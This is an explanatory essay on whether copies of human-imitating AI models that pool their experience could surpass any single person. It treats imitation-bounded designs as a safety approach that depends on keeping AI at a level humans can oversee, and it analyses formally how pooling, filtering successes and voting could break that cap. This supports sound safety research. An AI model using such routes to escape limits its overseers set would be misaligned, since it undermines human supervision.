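# Pooling Experience Across AI Copies: Can It Carry Human-Level Imitators Past Any Human?

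## What pooling is, and why it matters for AI built to stay at human level

Pooling is any process that lets what one running copy of an AI model has learned change how other copies of that model act. People have no close equivalent. A bookkeeper with thirty years' experience can write a manual or take on an apprentice, but the newcomer still needs years of practice. Copies of one model start out identical, and whatever they learn later is stored in computer files, which engineers can collect, combine and send to every copy at once.

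Pooling matters for AI safety because some researchers want to build AI out of imitators, models trained only to predict and reproduce what people do. They hope that a copy of human behaviour will stay about as capable as a human. But a thousand imitators that merge their experience might exceed that level. How quickly they could pass any single person, and whether a rule against merging would prevent it, depend first on what the imitators store and where.

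### Weights, copies and trajectories

The models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, which are very large sets of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight, and together the weights determine how the model behaves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, algorithms adjust the weights during training when the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller stage that adjusts the weights again by training the model further on chosen data, such as a collection of radiological images.

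The finished weights are a file, which an engineer can load onto servers a thousand times to run a thousand identical copies. The copies differ only in the text they are given, meaning the instructions, documents and conversation for the task. An agent is a copy that has tools, such as a web browser and accounting software, and plans its own steps towards a goal. A trajectory is the record of what the agent saw, thought and did on one task. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the history of a task as a sequence of observations, actions and rewards, and reports that chains of thought make up most of this history in language-model agents.

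Running a copy of a model does not change its weights. Developers freeze a frontier model's weights when they release it, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job changes nothing inside it. A chatbot that seems to remember its user is drawing on a separate database of notes. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models says the programming interface is stateless by default, so programmers must resend the whole conversation with every request. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of someone who writes a paper with a model's help and has to supply that paper again before starting the follow-up. These models lack continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience during use, of the kind people get on the job.

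### Three routes, and a thousand bookkeepers

Suppose a developer hires out a thousand copies of one model as bookkeepers to a thousand firms. The copies would have plenty to learn. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine frontier models in July 2026 on reconciling accounts, posting transactions and similar work. The best model met 56.4% of the graders' criteria on average, and no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks right on all eight attempts. Developers have released newer models since. Now suppose that in March the copy at a building-supplies firm works out, with an auditor's help, that a certain bank's export file lists every refund twice. Sixty of the firms use that bank. Without pooling, the other fifty-nine copies each have to discover the fault themselves or go on double-counting refunds, and the first copy has to discover it again in April unless it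 kept a note.

One remedy is fine-tuning on pooled trajectories. The developer gathers the records from all the firms, trains the model further on them and replaces every copy with the new version. The new weights cover the refund problem and whatever else the records contained, and the copies benefit at the next release, which may be days or months away. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a large-scale version imagined by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, in which agents go out to do jobs, then bring what they learned back to a "hive mind model" that absorbs it in batches. The essay also cautions that most jobs depend heavily on skills and context particular to one company. Sixty firms could use a lesson about the bank, but only the building-supplies firm needs to know where its owner keeps his receipts.

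A team at Microsoft Research has built a small working loop of this type, described in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The model reads a batch of trajectories one at a time and adds general lessons to a running list. Training then moves the lessons into the weights. The model answers without the list, and a frozen version of the same model that has the list scores each successive word of the answer. The training algorithm adjusts the first model's weights until its word-by-word probabilities come close to the frozen version's. The model ends up acting as if it had the list. The developers then send it back out, collect new trajectories and repeat.

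Nobody grades the results in this loop. The only information from outside the model is the text that the environment returns, such as a message that a move ran into a wall. Over successive rounds of 1,280 or 6,400 trajectories each, the models solved more of the held-out puzzles, and by the third round one model's responses were only about 70% of their original length. The written lessons also worked considerably better than the raw trajectories. But these models had at most eight billion parameters (roughly, weights) and learned from two grid puzzles, one game at a time, whereas experience from a thousand firms, each with its own house rules, would be much messier.

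Whether frequent fine-tuning is practical also depends on catastrophic forgetting, an old problem in which training a network on new material damages its earlier abilities. Sources disagree about how much this affects large models. Transformer calls the problem no less inevitable in modern language models than in the toy networks of 35 years ago, and cites some evidence that larger models may forget more. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* says that large pretrained models forget less. It makes the good argument that developers already train each model in several very different stages, which would not work if every stage wiped out the last. Forgetting therefore seems to be a drawback of frequent fine-tuning but not enough to rule it out.

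Weight averaging starts from separate training. Each copy's weights change in response to its own firm's records, so that after a while there are a thousand slightly different files. The developer then takes the mean. If θ₀ stands for the weights that all the copies began with and Δᵢ for the change in copy *i*, the merged model has the weights

θ₀ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀₀₀) / 1000.

Only the copies' weights need to be sent to the developer. The ledgers can stay with the firms, which is attractive to those that do not want their accounts on someone else's server. The other copies benefit once the developer has averaged the weights and sent out the result. However, averaging shrinks any adjustment that only some copies made. With a thousand copies, an adjustment made by one is reduced to a thousandth of its size, and one made by all sixty users of the bank is reduced to 6%, while habits that every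 copy acquired keep their full strength. The formula also does not guarantee that a network halfway between two good networks is itself any good, so this has to be tested by experiment.

With shared memory, the copies write and read text in a common store, and their weights never change. One copy might write, "this bank lists refunds twice; delete the second entry". The other fifty-nine can benefit within minutes, as soon as they look up the bank. Shared memory is already an ordinary commercial product. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a service that stores memories as files, lets several agents work on the same store at once without overwriting each other, and logs which agent and session each memory came from.

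The hard part is deciding what belongs in the store. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) share procedures among agents serving different users but keep each user's preferences separate. The duplicated refunds would go into the common pool, while one owner's wish to see travel costs in a separate account would not. On a test of navigating real websites, agents with the shared pool got 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points more steps right, depending on the model, than agents with only their own user's history. In tests of personal assistance and coding, agents that could also see other users' preferences scored lower on average than agents that shared only procedures, for all four models.

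People disagree about whether adding to a store of notes counts as learning on the job. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a LessWrong post, says it is not "real" continual learning, though it accepts that others may use the term more loosely. The post argues that no system of scratchpads could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert, because those years build new ways of thinking, while a scratchpad only keeps track of information. A commenter replied that a database might eventually hold the usable knowledge of a thousand textbooks nobody has written yet, and that it would be somewhat arbitrary to deny that this was real continual learning. The commenter has a fair case for bookkeeping, since much of the job consists of facts about banks, tax rules and software that can each be written in a sentence. An experienced bookkeeper's ability to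 notice that an invoice looks wrong is harder to write down. The two kinds of storage can also be combined, as in the Microsoft loop, where lessons are first recorded as text and later trained into the model's weights.

### Parallel work, speed and duplication

A thousand copies of an AI can close a thousand sets of books in one night without any of them becoming a better bookkeeper. This is parallel work, which adds output but not skill. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announces features for both parallel work and pooling. One lets a lead agent break a job into pieces and give each to a specialist, and Netflix's platform team uses it to go through logs from hundreds of software builds. The other, called dreaming, pools experience by reviewing past sessions on a schedule, picking out mistakes and methods that recur across agents, and rewriting the memory they draw on. Splitting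 up the logs is mostly parallel work, but the specialists share a file system, so one agent's finding can change what another does before the job is over. Anyone drafting a ban on pooling would have to say whether it covers this kind of sharing.

Faster thinking is also different from pooling. A copy that runs ten times as fast finishes the day's invoices early and can spend longer on the hard ones, but it still sees only one firm's books and closes them only once a month. Speed helps more when the material does not run out. A copy that read tax law at ten times human pace, and retained what it learned, would get through forty years of human reading in four years without help from any other copy.

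Duplication is the easiest of the three to mistake for pooling. The developer could let one copy work for a year at the best-run firm, save it with everything it has learned, and install that version at the other 999. Every firm would then have a better bookkeeper, but no copy would know anything the original didn't, because nothing from different instances has been merged. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, discusses copying and merging separately. Under "Copy", a company reproduces its best engineer as often as it can pay for the computing. Under "Merge", a central model absorbs every customer conversation and engineering decision that its copies have seen, which adds up to more experience than any single learner had. The essay is openly speculative, with a stated 25% chance of being roughly right, but the distinction doesn't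 depend on its forecast.

### The limit, and two ways past it

An imitation-bounded design is an AI system whose makers rely on imitation to cap its ability. They train it on what people do and don't reward it for getting better results than people get. Cognitive emulation is one such proposal. The safety case rests on people's experience of supervising one another. They can follow a colleague's reasoning, catch errors and usually repair the harm that one person does. They may not be able to do the same with a system far more capable than they are, so the safety case depends on the cap holding.

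There is some reason to expect the cap to hold for a single copy with frozen weights. The LessWrong post argues that such an imitator can reproduce "Joe today", and even Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but not the years-long process by which Joe would build a new field. Joe's brain changes as he learns, and the imitator would have to mimic those changes with fixed weights. If that is right, growth has to come from learning machinery that developers add around the imitator, and pooling is the part of that machinery that has no human counterpart.

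The cap, or individual human limit, is the most that one person could know or do after a full working life of learning. In bookkeeping, that means about forty years of ledgers. The thousand copies get through a thousand years of ledgers in one year, or twenty-five careers, although much of that work is processing nearly identical invoices.

A system can pass the human limit in breadth, by mastering more fields than anyone could, or in depth, by beating the best specialist within one. Models passed the limit in breadth of recall long ago. According to Transformer, they may hold more raw knowledge than 100,000 people combined, and they got it by imitating the writing of many people, with no pooling among copies. It is less clear whether they have passed it in breadth of practical mastery, but pooling is well suited to helping them do so. The thousand copies keep books for dentists, shipping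 agents and restaurants, so a store or a set of weights that combines their lessons covers more trades than any accountant has worked in. The results of Hu and colleagues also suggest that pooling helps with breadth. Sharing helped most where an agent had little relevant experience of its own, and in the website test the researchers had removed the agent's own experience of the site in question. Those gains came from filling gaps, so they are little evidence of whether an agent that already knows a site well would get better still.

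Deeper expertise in a single field requires more than pooled records. A specialist in tax fraud may meet a particular scheme five times in her career, while a thousand copies might meet it fifty times in a year. A model fine-tuned on all fifty cases could learn to recognise the scheme better than she does, but someone, such as an auditor or a court, has to establish which cases really were fraud. Without that outside signal, the pooled records contain fifty guesses by the same model, all with the same blind spots.

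## The argument that copies able to merge would surpass any person

The idea that merging copies would outgrow any human is older than today's chatbots. It rests on four premises:

1. **Copying.** A developer can run many copies of one learner and give each of them different work.
2. **Learning.** Each copy learns from its work about as well as a person would.
3. **Merging.** The developer can combine what the copies learned into one system, and most of it survives.
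4. **Excess.** The combined learning is more than one person could acquire in a working life.

If all four hold, the merged system passes the individual human limit without anyone having to invent a better learning algorithm. Copying is already routine, but the other three are open to dispute, and the early writers did not all rely on the same ones.

### Superorganisms, skill modules and hourly updates

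Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. A superorganism is a group of related emulations whose members accept deletion for the sake of the group. Such a group could save a worker's state when it is most alert, start a fresh copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold. The group could also run controlled experiments in education by teaching thousands or millions of copies in different ways, using the best performers as the template for the next generation, and deleting the rest.

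This process duplicates and selects copies but never merges them. Suppose a thousand copies study for a year, the best one becomes the template for the next thousand, and the cycle runs ten times. The copies complete 10,000 years of study in total, but the final template remembers only ten. All that remains of the other 9,990 is the examiners' knowledge of which teaching methods worked. Such a lineage could still improve a good deal, so a ban on merging might not hold copies at human level.

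Sotala (2012) comes closer to pooling in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, which treats copying and the transfer of skills as separate advantages. The advantage of copying is mainly its lower cost. Raising an American child to 18 cost between $216,000 and $252,000, while a new digital mind needs only hardware to run on. With skill transfer, a mind that has mastered something can pass the skill to all the others as a self-contained module. In the extreme case, a whole population would rely on a few modules for nearly everything, and each member would learn very little for itself. But this works only to the extent that a skill can be separated from the rest of the mind. If bookkeeping skill is spread through an entire network, for example, there may be no separate module to copy. Sotala also warns that the advantage shrinks if minds turn out to be hard to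 understand and modify.

In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI Impacts reproduces in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Nick Bostrom imagines a billion copies of one program that synchronise their databases, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour. A forty-year career is about 80,000 working hours, so the copies would get through the equivalent of 12,500 careers between updates. Bostrom adds that the copies need a standard format for what they know, which first-generation brain emulations would not have, so the wait-free merging he describes would exclude the minds Shulman wrote about.

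Copies of a language model easily meet Bostrom's condition, since they share a file format and can all read English. But synchronised databases only give every copy access to a billion hours of notes, which doesn't mean each copy could do everything that the copies that wrote them could. For that, the copies would have to share the weights themselves.

### Hinton's argument from shared weights

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, begins with hardware. Digital chips carry out instructions exactly, so the same weights produce the same behaviour on any suitable machine. This exactness requires a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing. Hinton notes in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that it also makes a digital model immortal, because if one computer fails, another can run the same weights. Brains use far less energy, but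 each one learns to exploit the quirks of its own neurons, so its connection strengths would be useless in another brain and its knowledge dies with it.

A brain can pass on what it knows only by producing behaviour, mostly speech, for another brain to mimic. Hinton calls this slow and painful. Digital copies can instead average their weight changes, so each copy benefits from the data the others were trained on. According to Hinton, this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

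For a single step of the simplest kind of training, the mathematics backs him completely. Let *Lᵢ*(θ) be the error that copy *i* makes on its own data with weights θ. The gradient ∇*Lᵢ* gives the direction in which that error rises fastest, and the copy moves its weights a small distance η the other way. If *n* copies start from the same weights θ₀ and average their results, the new weights are

(1/*n*) Σ [θ₀ − η∇*Lᵢ*(θ₀)] = θ₀ − η∇[(1/*n*) Σ *Lᵢ*](θ₀).

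The right-hand side is exactly the step that one model would have taken after seeing all the data. But the equation holds only because every copy computed its gradient at the same θ₀. Once the copies have taken several steps separately, their parameters differ, and the average of those parameters may not be a point that a single model would have reached.

Developers train large models in this lock-step way, with copies on many chips combining their changes at every step. GPT-4's huge store of knowledge is therefore evidence about copies that never drifted far apart and were in effect one very fast reader. A thousand copies that work separately as bookkeepers for three months before merging would have much longer to drift apart.

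Hinton has given different estimates of how much more information digital agents can share than people can by speaking. In a Hobart lecture in January 2026, summarised in Stellar Moments' *AI and Our Future* (2026), he said that two agents can share a billion bits by averaging their weights, while a sentence carries about 100. That is a ratio of ten million. On Alex Kantrowitz's podcast, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he put the exchange at about a trillion bits for a hypothetical network with a trillion connections, which would make the ratio ten billion.

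The ratio grows with the network because it measures how much data the copies transmit, not how much they learn. If a developer trained the bookkeeping copy on its discovery about the doubled refunds, the resulting weight change might contain a trillion numbers, but the only information new to the other copies would fit in one sentence.

Information theory makes the point exact. Write Δ for the copy's weight change and *D* for the data that produced it. Anyone who has the starting weights θ₀, the training procedure and *D* can recompute Δ. So, with *H* standing for information in bits and any random choices in training held fixed,

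*H*(Δ | θ₀) ≤ *H*(*D* | θ₀).

The weight change Δ can give a copy that already has θ₀ no more new information than the data *D* could. If *D* is a 100-bit sentence, Δ carries at most 100 bits of new information for that copy, however large the file is.

People also learn more from speech than its bit count suggests. An auditor who tells a trainee "that's a loan, not a sale" may change how the trainee reads every contract on file, because the trainee already knows what each term implies.

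Hinton's argument is still important without the ratio, because copies can share skills in a way that people can't, however fast they communicate. Weight changes can carry skills that nobody knows how to put into words, such as noticing when an invoice looks wrong, and a thousand copies can receive them at once without practice.

### Patel's merged worker and Sutskever's reply

Dwarkesh Patel combined these ideas in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He thinks models make poor employees mainly because they don't improve on the job. He compares working with them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong, which wouldn't teach anyone to play Charlie Parker.

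But if developers fix this, copies would spread through the economy, each learning its job as a person does, and would combine what they learned. One model would in effect be learning every job in the world. Patel concludes that it "might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly", even without further progress in algorithms.

The word "functionally" matters because the merged worker need not be better than the best human at anything. No person can do every job, so a model that did all of them competently would satisfy the premise of excess. The argument therefore depends mainly on the learning premise, and Patel gave only even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a human does. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he also expected diminishing returns as the number of copies grew.

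In November 2025 Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, put the argument to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence. The argument was Patel's, though it is easy to attribute it to Sutskever. Patel had just summed up Sutskever's idea of superintelligence as a mind that can learn to do every job, and Sutskever had answered "Yes". Patel then described instances that learn different jobs and combine what they learn, and asked whether Sutskever expected an intelligence explosion from broad deployment.

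Sutskever's reply was about the economy, and he neither endorsed nor disputed the claim about merging. He thought rapid growth was likely, because there would be a strong push to deploy such efficient learners unless regulation stopped it. He thought very rapid growth was possible, but said it was "hard to know" how rapid, since the world is big and its parts move at different speeds.

Later in the interview he came closer to disputing it. Patel suggested that a single company could have an instance learn every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said he had a strong intuition that things would not go that way. He expected companies to specialise because becoming superb at a field such as litigation takes an investment in computing and experience that rivals wouldn't want to repeat. He also doubted that many copies of himself would add much, since a research team needs people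 who think differently. He would welcome a cap on the power of the strongest AI but was not sure how anyone could impose one.

The point about specialisation is a forecast of what companies will choose to do, and it doesn't challenge the argument's premises. If merging works, a company that already has a litigator and an accountant built from the same model could combine them without repeating either one's training. His doubt about literal copies matters more because it concerns what the copies could add to one another, but it applies most strongly to copies working on the same problem. Patel's copies would be learning different things in different jobs.

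### How much each copy learns

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár objected to the learning premise, arguing that parallel copies help little if each learns far less from an interaction than a person does.

Slow learning need not defeat the argument, because many copies can make up for it if there is enough experience for all of them. Suppose a copy learns a fraction *e* of what a person would learn from the same interactions. If *n* copies each have as many interactions as the person, and their lessons never overlap, the merged system learns *n* × *e* times as much as the person. A thousand copies that each learn a thousandth as well as a person would together learn as much as one person, and a million would learn a thousand times as much.

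Even when copies pool their experience, they often have too few cases to learn from. If a tax-fraud specialist can learn to recognise a scheme from five cases and the model needs 5,000, a thousand copies that together see fifty cases a year will need a century to see enough.

Two prominent researchers said in 2025 that the underlying problem remained. In his interview with Patel, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each move. In September, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results), told a conference in Shanghai that AI needs continual learning and meta-learning, or learning how to learn. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025) quotes him as adding that "we don't yet have"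 them.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the gap is one of degree. In a comment on Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he suggests that people on the job mostly notice whether something went well and adjust, and that reinforcement learning can do much the same. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each adjustment, but they are improving at both. Developers can also work around the weakness by building practice environments, applying more computing to scarce feedback, and training on far more data than any person sees, then deploying the result many times. That last method makes up for poor learning with more data and more copies, so it works best where Huszár's objection was already weakest.

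Greenblatt also estimates in his comment that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. He expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon, each equal to more than 3,000 human lifetimes. If machines could learn as much per operation as the best humans, vastly superhuman AI would follow almost at once. Greenblatt infers that they must either learn less from each example or use more computing on it. If learning well takes a great deal of computing, Patel's merged worker may still arrive, but not "quite rapidly".

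Part of Huszár's objection no longer holds, because the models in the Microsoft Research loop have since improved without a grader. But they used over a thousand attempts per round at simple puzzles, far more than most people would need. So the objection is now much weaker where experience is plentiful and easy to get, but it remains strong where cases are rare.

Patel's argument also begins with a learner as good as a human, and an imitator with frozen weights may not be one.

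### Every job, or one job better than anyone

Even if we grant all four premises, the argument shows only that the copies would surpass any person in breadth of knowledge. Hinton illustrates this breadth in another talk, reported by Stellar Moments. A thousand students arrive at a university with a thousand courses. Each takes a different course, they keep sharing weights, and after a few years they all know the content of every course, which no human graduate could match. But they would not necessarily know more chemistry than the student who took the chemistry course.

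According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom's book makes a similar distinction between collective superintelligence, in which many smaller minds work together, and quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice. The collective kind is best at tasks that split into parallel parts. The guide gives looking up a fact online as an example of a task that splits badly, because ten people would be only a bit quicker than one. Bostrom thinks each kind could eventually produce the other, but a merged worker who has learned every human job has so far reached only the collective kind.

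Deep expertise may split badly too, because later lessons often depend on earlier ones. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a rule about computers that also gives a rough idea of the problem for learners. If a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel, *n* processors speed it up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

Suppose nine-tenths of mastering tax law consists of learning separate facts, which copies can divide among themselves, and the other tenth must be learned in order. A thousand copies would then master it about ten times as fast as one. If half must be learned in order, they would be just under twice as fast. Learning a thousand unrelated trades can be almost entirely divided, so *f* is close to 1 and the copies gain the most speed.

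Broad knowledge can still lead to deeper knowledge if ideas from one field solve a problem in another. According to Stellar Moments, Hinton said in the Hobart lecture that he had asked GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that both are chain reactions, on very different scales of time and energy. Hinton thinks that squeezing a vast amount of knowledge into a limited number of connections forces a network to find such similarities. He may be right, and a model that had worked in both insurance and customs might notice a fraud that specialists in each would miss. But a physicist who knew how compost heats up could have given GPT-4's answer. When someone in Hobart asked how models could get beyond human knowledge, Hinton talked about Go programs that play against themselves and models that look for contradictions in their own beliefs, neither of which requires copies to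 merge.

Whether merging would deepen a field also depends on what is holding the field back. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science is organised, saying it produces far more than scientists can absorb or even notice. Others blamed the loss of easy discoveries. A graphene researcher recalled that the field's first, Nobel-winning experiment was fairly simple, and that each of his own was much harder than the one before. Nobody in the thread had data that could settle it. Merged copies would greatly help with the first problem, since each could have absorbed the whole literature, but they would still have to do the experiments if the second is the cause.

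## When training on copies' own behaviour adds anything: formal results and the chess experiment

A bookkeeping copy's trajectory mixes text from outside the model, such as the bank's export file or an auditor's correction, with text that the copy wrote itself. The model may learn something from the outside text, but an imitator learns nothing from the copies' own text if it is used unaltered, however many copies contribute. It can learn more from that text if developers change how the copies sample words, and much more if they keep only the attempts that worked, though that is no longer imitation.

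### Why unfiltered records teach nothing

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the model writes a text *x* in a given situation, and let *q*(*x*) be the probability after further training. Imitation training adjusts the weights to make the training text as probable as possible. If that text consists of the model's own samples, training minimises the expected value of −log *q*(*x*) with *x* drawn from *p*, which splits into two parts:

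E[−log *q*(*x*)] = *H*(*p*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*).

*H*(*p*) measures how varied the original model's output was, and no choice of *q* affects it. KL(*p* ‖ *q*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q* is from *p*. It is never negative and is zero only when *q* = *p*. So the best result training can reach is the model the developer started with.

A team at Apple, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, prove the same thing by looking at the direction in which training pushes the weights. Averaged over the model's own samples, that push is

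Σ *p*(*x*) ∇log *p*(*x*) = ∇ Σ *p*(*x*) = ∇1 = 0,

because probabilities always add up to one. Any real batch of samples still gives a small random push, since by luck some texts turn up more often than they should. With *n* times as many records, the random part shrinks by a factor of √*n*. A thousand copies that pool their unfiltered records therefore come closer to learning exactly nothing than one copy does.

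The proof assumes that the model in training gets the same input the copy had when it wrote the text. That assumption doesn't hold in the Microsoft Research loop, where the frozen version's input includes a list of lessons drawn from the environment's responses and the trained model's input does not. The target is therefore *p*(*x* | lessons) instead of *p*(*x*).

### What temperature changes

A language model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next word a probability, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, *T*, raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a lower one favours the most likely words, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. When the temperature is close to zero, the model almost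 always picks the most likely word.

Suppose a copy has to classify a payment and gives "rent" a probability of 60%, "repairs" 30% and "equipment" 10%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares those probabilities and rescales them, so the copy writes "rent" 78% of the time. If the developer trains the model on these samples, its probability for "rent" rises to 78%, and a second round of sampling and training raises it to 94%, even if the payment wasn't rent.

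The Apple team's main experiment seems at first to contradict their proof. They had a model answer about 10,000 programming problems once each, then trained it on those answers without checking whether they were correct. One model, Qwen3-30B-Instruct, improved from 42.4% to 55.3% on a programming test. In a deliberately bad run at a temperature of 2.0, about 62% of the samples contained no usable code, yet the model still improved to 48.1%.

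Good examples can't explain that. Zhang, Bai and colleagues trace the gains to the sampling settings, which shifted the temperature and, in every run but the bad one, also discarded unlikely words at each step. The model was learning to match an edited version of its own behaviour. Where only one continuation of a program makes sense, discarding unlikely words removes slips, and where several approaches would work, the higher temperature keeps them all available. No single temperature could do both for the original model, whose best score across the settings they tried was 43.5%. They conclude that the model already had the ability and that ordinary sampling failed to bring it out. One answer per problem was enough, so a single copy could have written the whole training set.

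### Keeping only the successes

Selection can change a model much more. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain account reconciliation 20% of the time, using one of four methods. A thousand copies each try it once, and about 200 succeed. The developer deletes the other 800 or so records and trains the model on the rest.

| Method | Balances the account? | Share of attempts before | Share in the training data |
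|---|---|---|---|
| Match by reference number | Yes | 15% | 75% |
| Match by amount and date | Yes | 5% | 25% |
| Match by amount only | No | 50% | 0% |
| Match by customer name | No | 30% | 0% |

If *R*(*x*) is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the model now learns to match

*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) *R*(*x*) / 0.2.

Every successful attempt becomes five times as likely, and a model that fitted this target perfectly would balance this account every time. In practice, a trained model does less well on new accounts. The training also leaves the two working methods in their old ratio of three to one, even if the rarer one is better, and it can't add a fifth method that no copy tried.

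Training on the copies' behaviour after deleting the failures looks like imitation to the developer because it uses the same code. But *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that the target is a reward-weighted distribution, which doesn't match the behaviour of any person or model. Deleting the failures therefore rewards results, which the makers of an imitation-bounded design have promised not to do. The developer can also deploy the improved copies and filter their behaviour again, and the procedure has no rule for stopping at human level. Some game-playing programs surpassed the humans they learned from by training in a related way.

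How much selection improves the model depends on how well the check rejects wrong attempts. Suppose it accepts every correct attempt and a quarter of the wrong ones. Each round then multiplies the odds of a correct attempt by four, so a success rate of 20% becomes 50% and then 80%. A check that accepts everything leaves the rate at 20%. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) reports this kind of compounding in practice. With a strict check that ran each program the model wrote, each round added to the gains of the last, until the model beat a conventionally trained one on all 25 held-out tasks. The improvement rose roughly in step with the share of accepted programs that were correct.

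A model can even check its own answers. *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) gave the small model Qwen3-4B tens of thousands of questions without answers, had it judge its own solutions in three stages, and kept only those that passed every time. After training on these, with no outside signal of which answers were right, the model scored 16.7 percentage points higher in mathematics, 11.1 in science and 8.3 in coding. The gain seems to come from the model being better at spotting bad answers than at avoiding them. If so, improvement should stop once the two abilities are equal.

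Training on unfiltered answers made Lee and Liang's model worse at coding, whereas Apple's model improved. Different sampling settings may explain this. Lee and Liang sampled answers at a temperature of 0.8, while the best run in one of Apple's searches used a temperature of 2.0 and chose only from the ten most likely tokens at each step.

### When nothing succeeds

If no copy ever balances the account, the developer has no records to keep. Reinforcement learning has the same problem. Its usual form for language models compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem, so when every reward is zero, every difference is zero too. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run on a task that was too hard, where the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 training steps. *POPE* (2026) reports that when a problem set mixes easy and hard problems, the model keeps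 improving on the easy ones and stops learning from the hard ones.

More sophisticated training methods don't necessarily help a model that never produces a correct answer. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tried methods that reward intermediate steps, encourage variety or assign credit more precisely, and none helped in this case. Adding easier versions of the task worked, and the model eventually solved the hard version too. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes another approach, which starts by giving a program partial credit for each test it passes.

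Pooling is most useful when the success rate is just above zero. If one attempt in a thousand works, a copy that makes ten attempts has about a 1% chance of seeing a success. A thousand copies making ten attempts each would average about ten successes in total, and every copy could learn from all of them. People do something similar when one laboratory publishes a technique that hundreds of others failed to find, but each reader still has to learn to carry it out.

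### A majority vote among teachers

Imitators can outdo their teachers without any reward if they have many teachers who make different mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give this a formal definition. Let *fᵢ*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that teacher *i* gives answer *y* to question *x*, and let *R* be the average score over a set of test questions. The score only measures performance, and the model never sees it. An imitator *f̂* trained on *k* teachers transcends them if

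*R*(*f̂*) > max *R*(*fᵢ*),

which means that it scores higher than the best of them.

At ordinary temperature, a perfect imitator of a mixed group of teachers can't outscore the best of them in this setting. It gives each answer as often as the group does, so its score is the average of the teachers' scores, which can't exceed the best teacher's score. At a temperature near zero, the imitator always gives the answer that the teachers as a group make most likely, which amounts to a majority vote. By the theorem, low-temperature sampling beats the best teacher exactly when this majority vote does.

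The proof assumes unlimited data and teachers who all answer the same questions and contribute equally. The vote helps only if the teachers also put reasonable weight on good answers and their mistakes are scattered. One teacher is enough if all of that teacher's mistakes are random.

Take three accountants who each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no tax question correctly, independently of one another. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

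0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

An imitator of the three scores 70% at ordinary temperature and 78.4% near zero. With five such accountants, it would score 83.7%.

Suppose the accountants are replaced by copies of one model that has misunderstood the rule on leased vehicles. If the copies all get the same 30% of questions wrong, every vote is unanimous and the majority scores 70%, however many copies vote. Voting helps if each copy makes mistakes at random, but asking one copy the same question several times would work just as well.

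*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version. As the number of voters grows, the majority ends up wrong on the questions where shared causes push each voter's chance of being right below one half. A common rule of thumb converts *n* voters whose errors have correlation *ρ* into

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), on competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth 2.6 independent votes. By the same formula a thousand attempts are worth 3.3. The obvious remedy is to tell each copy to try a different strategy, and the paper reports that this didn't work.

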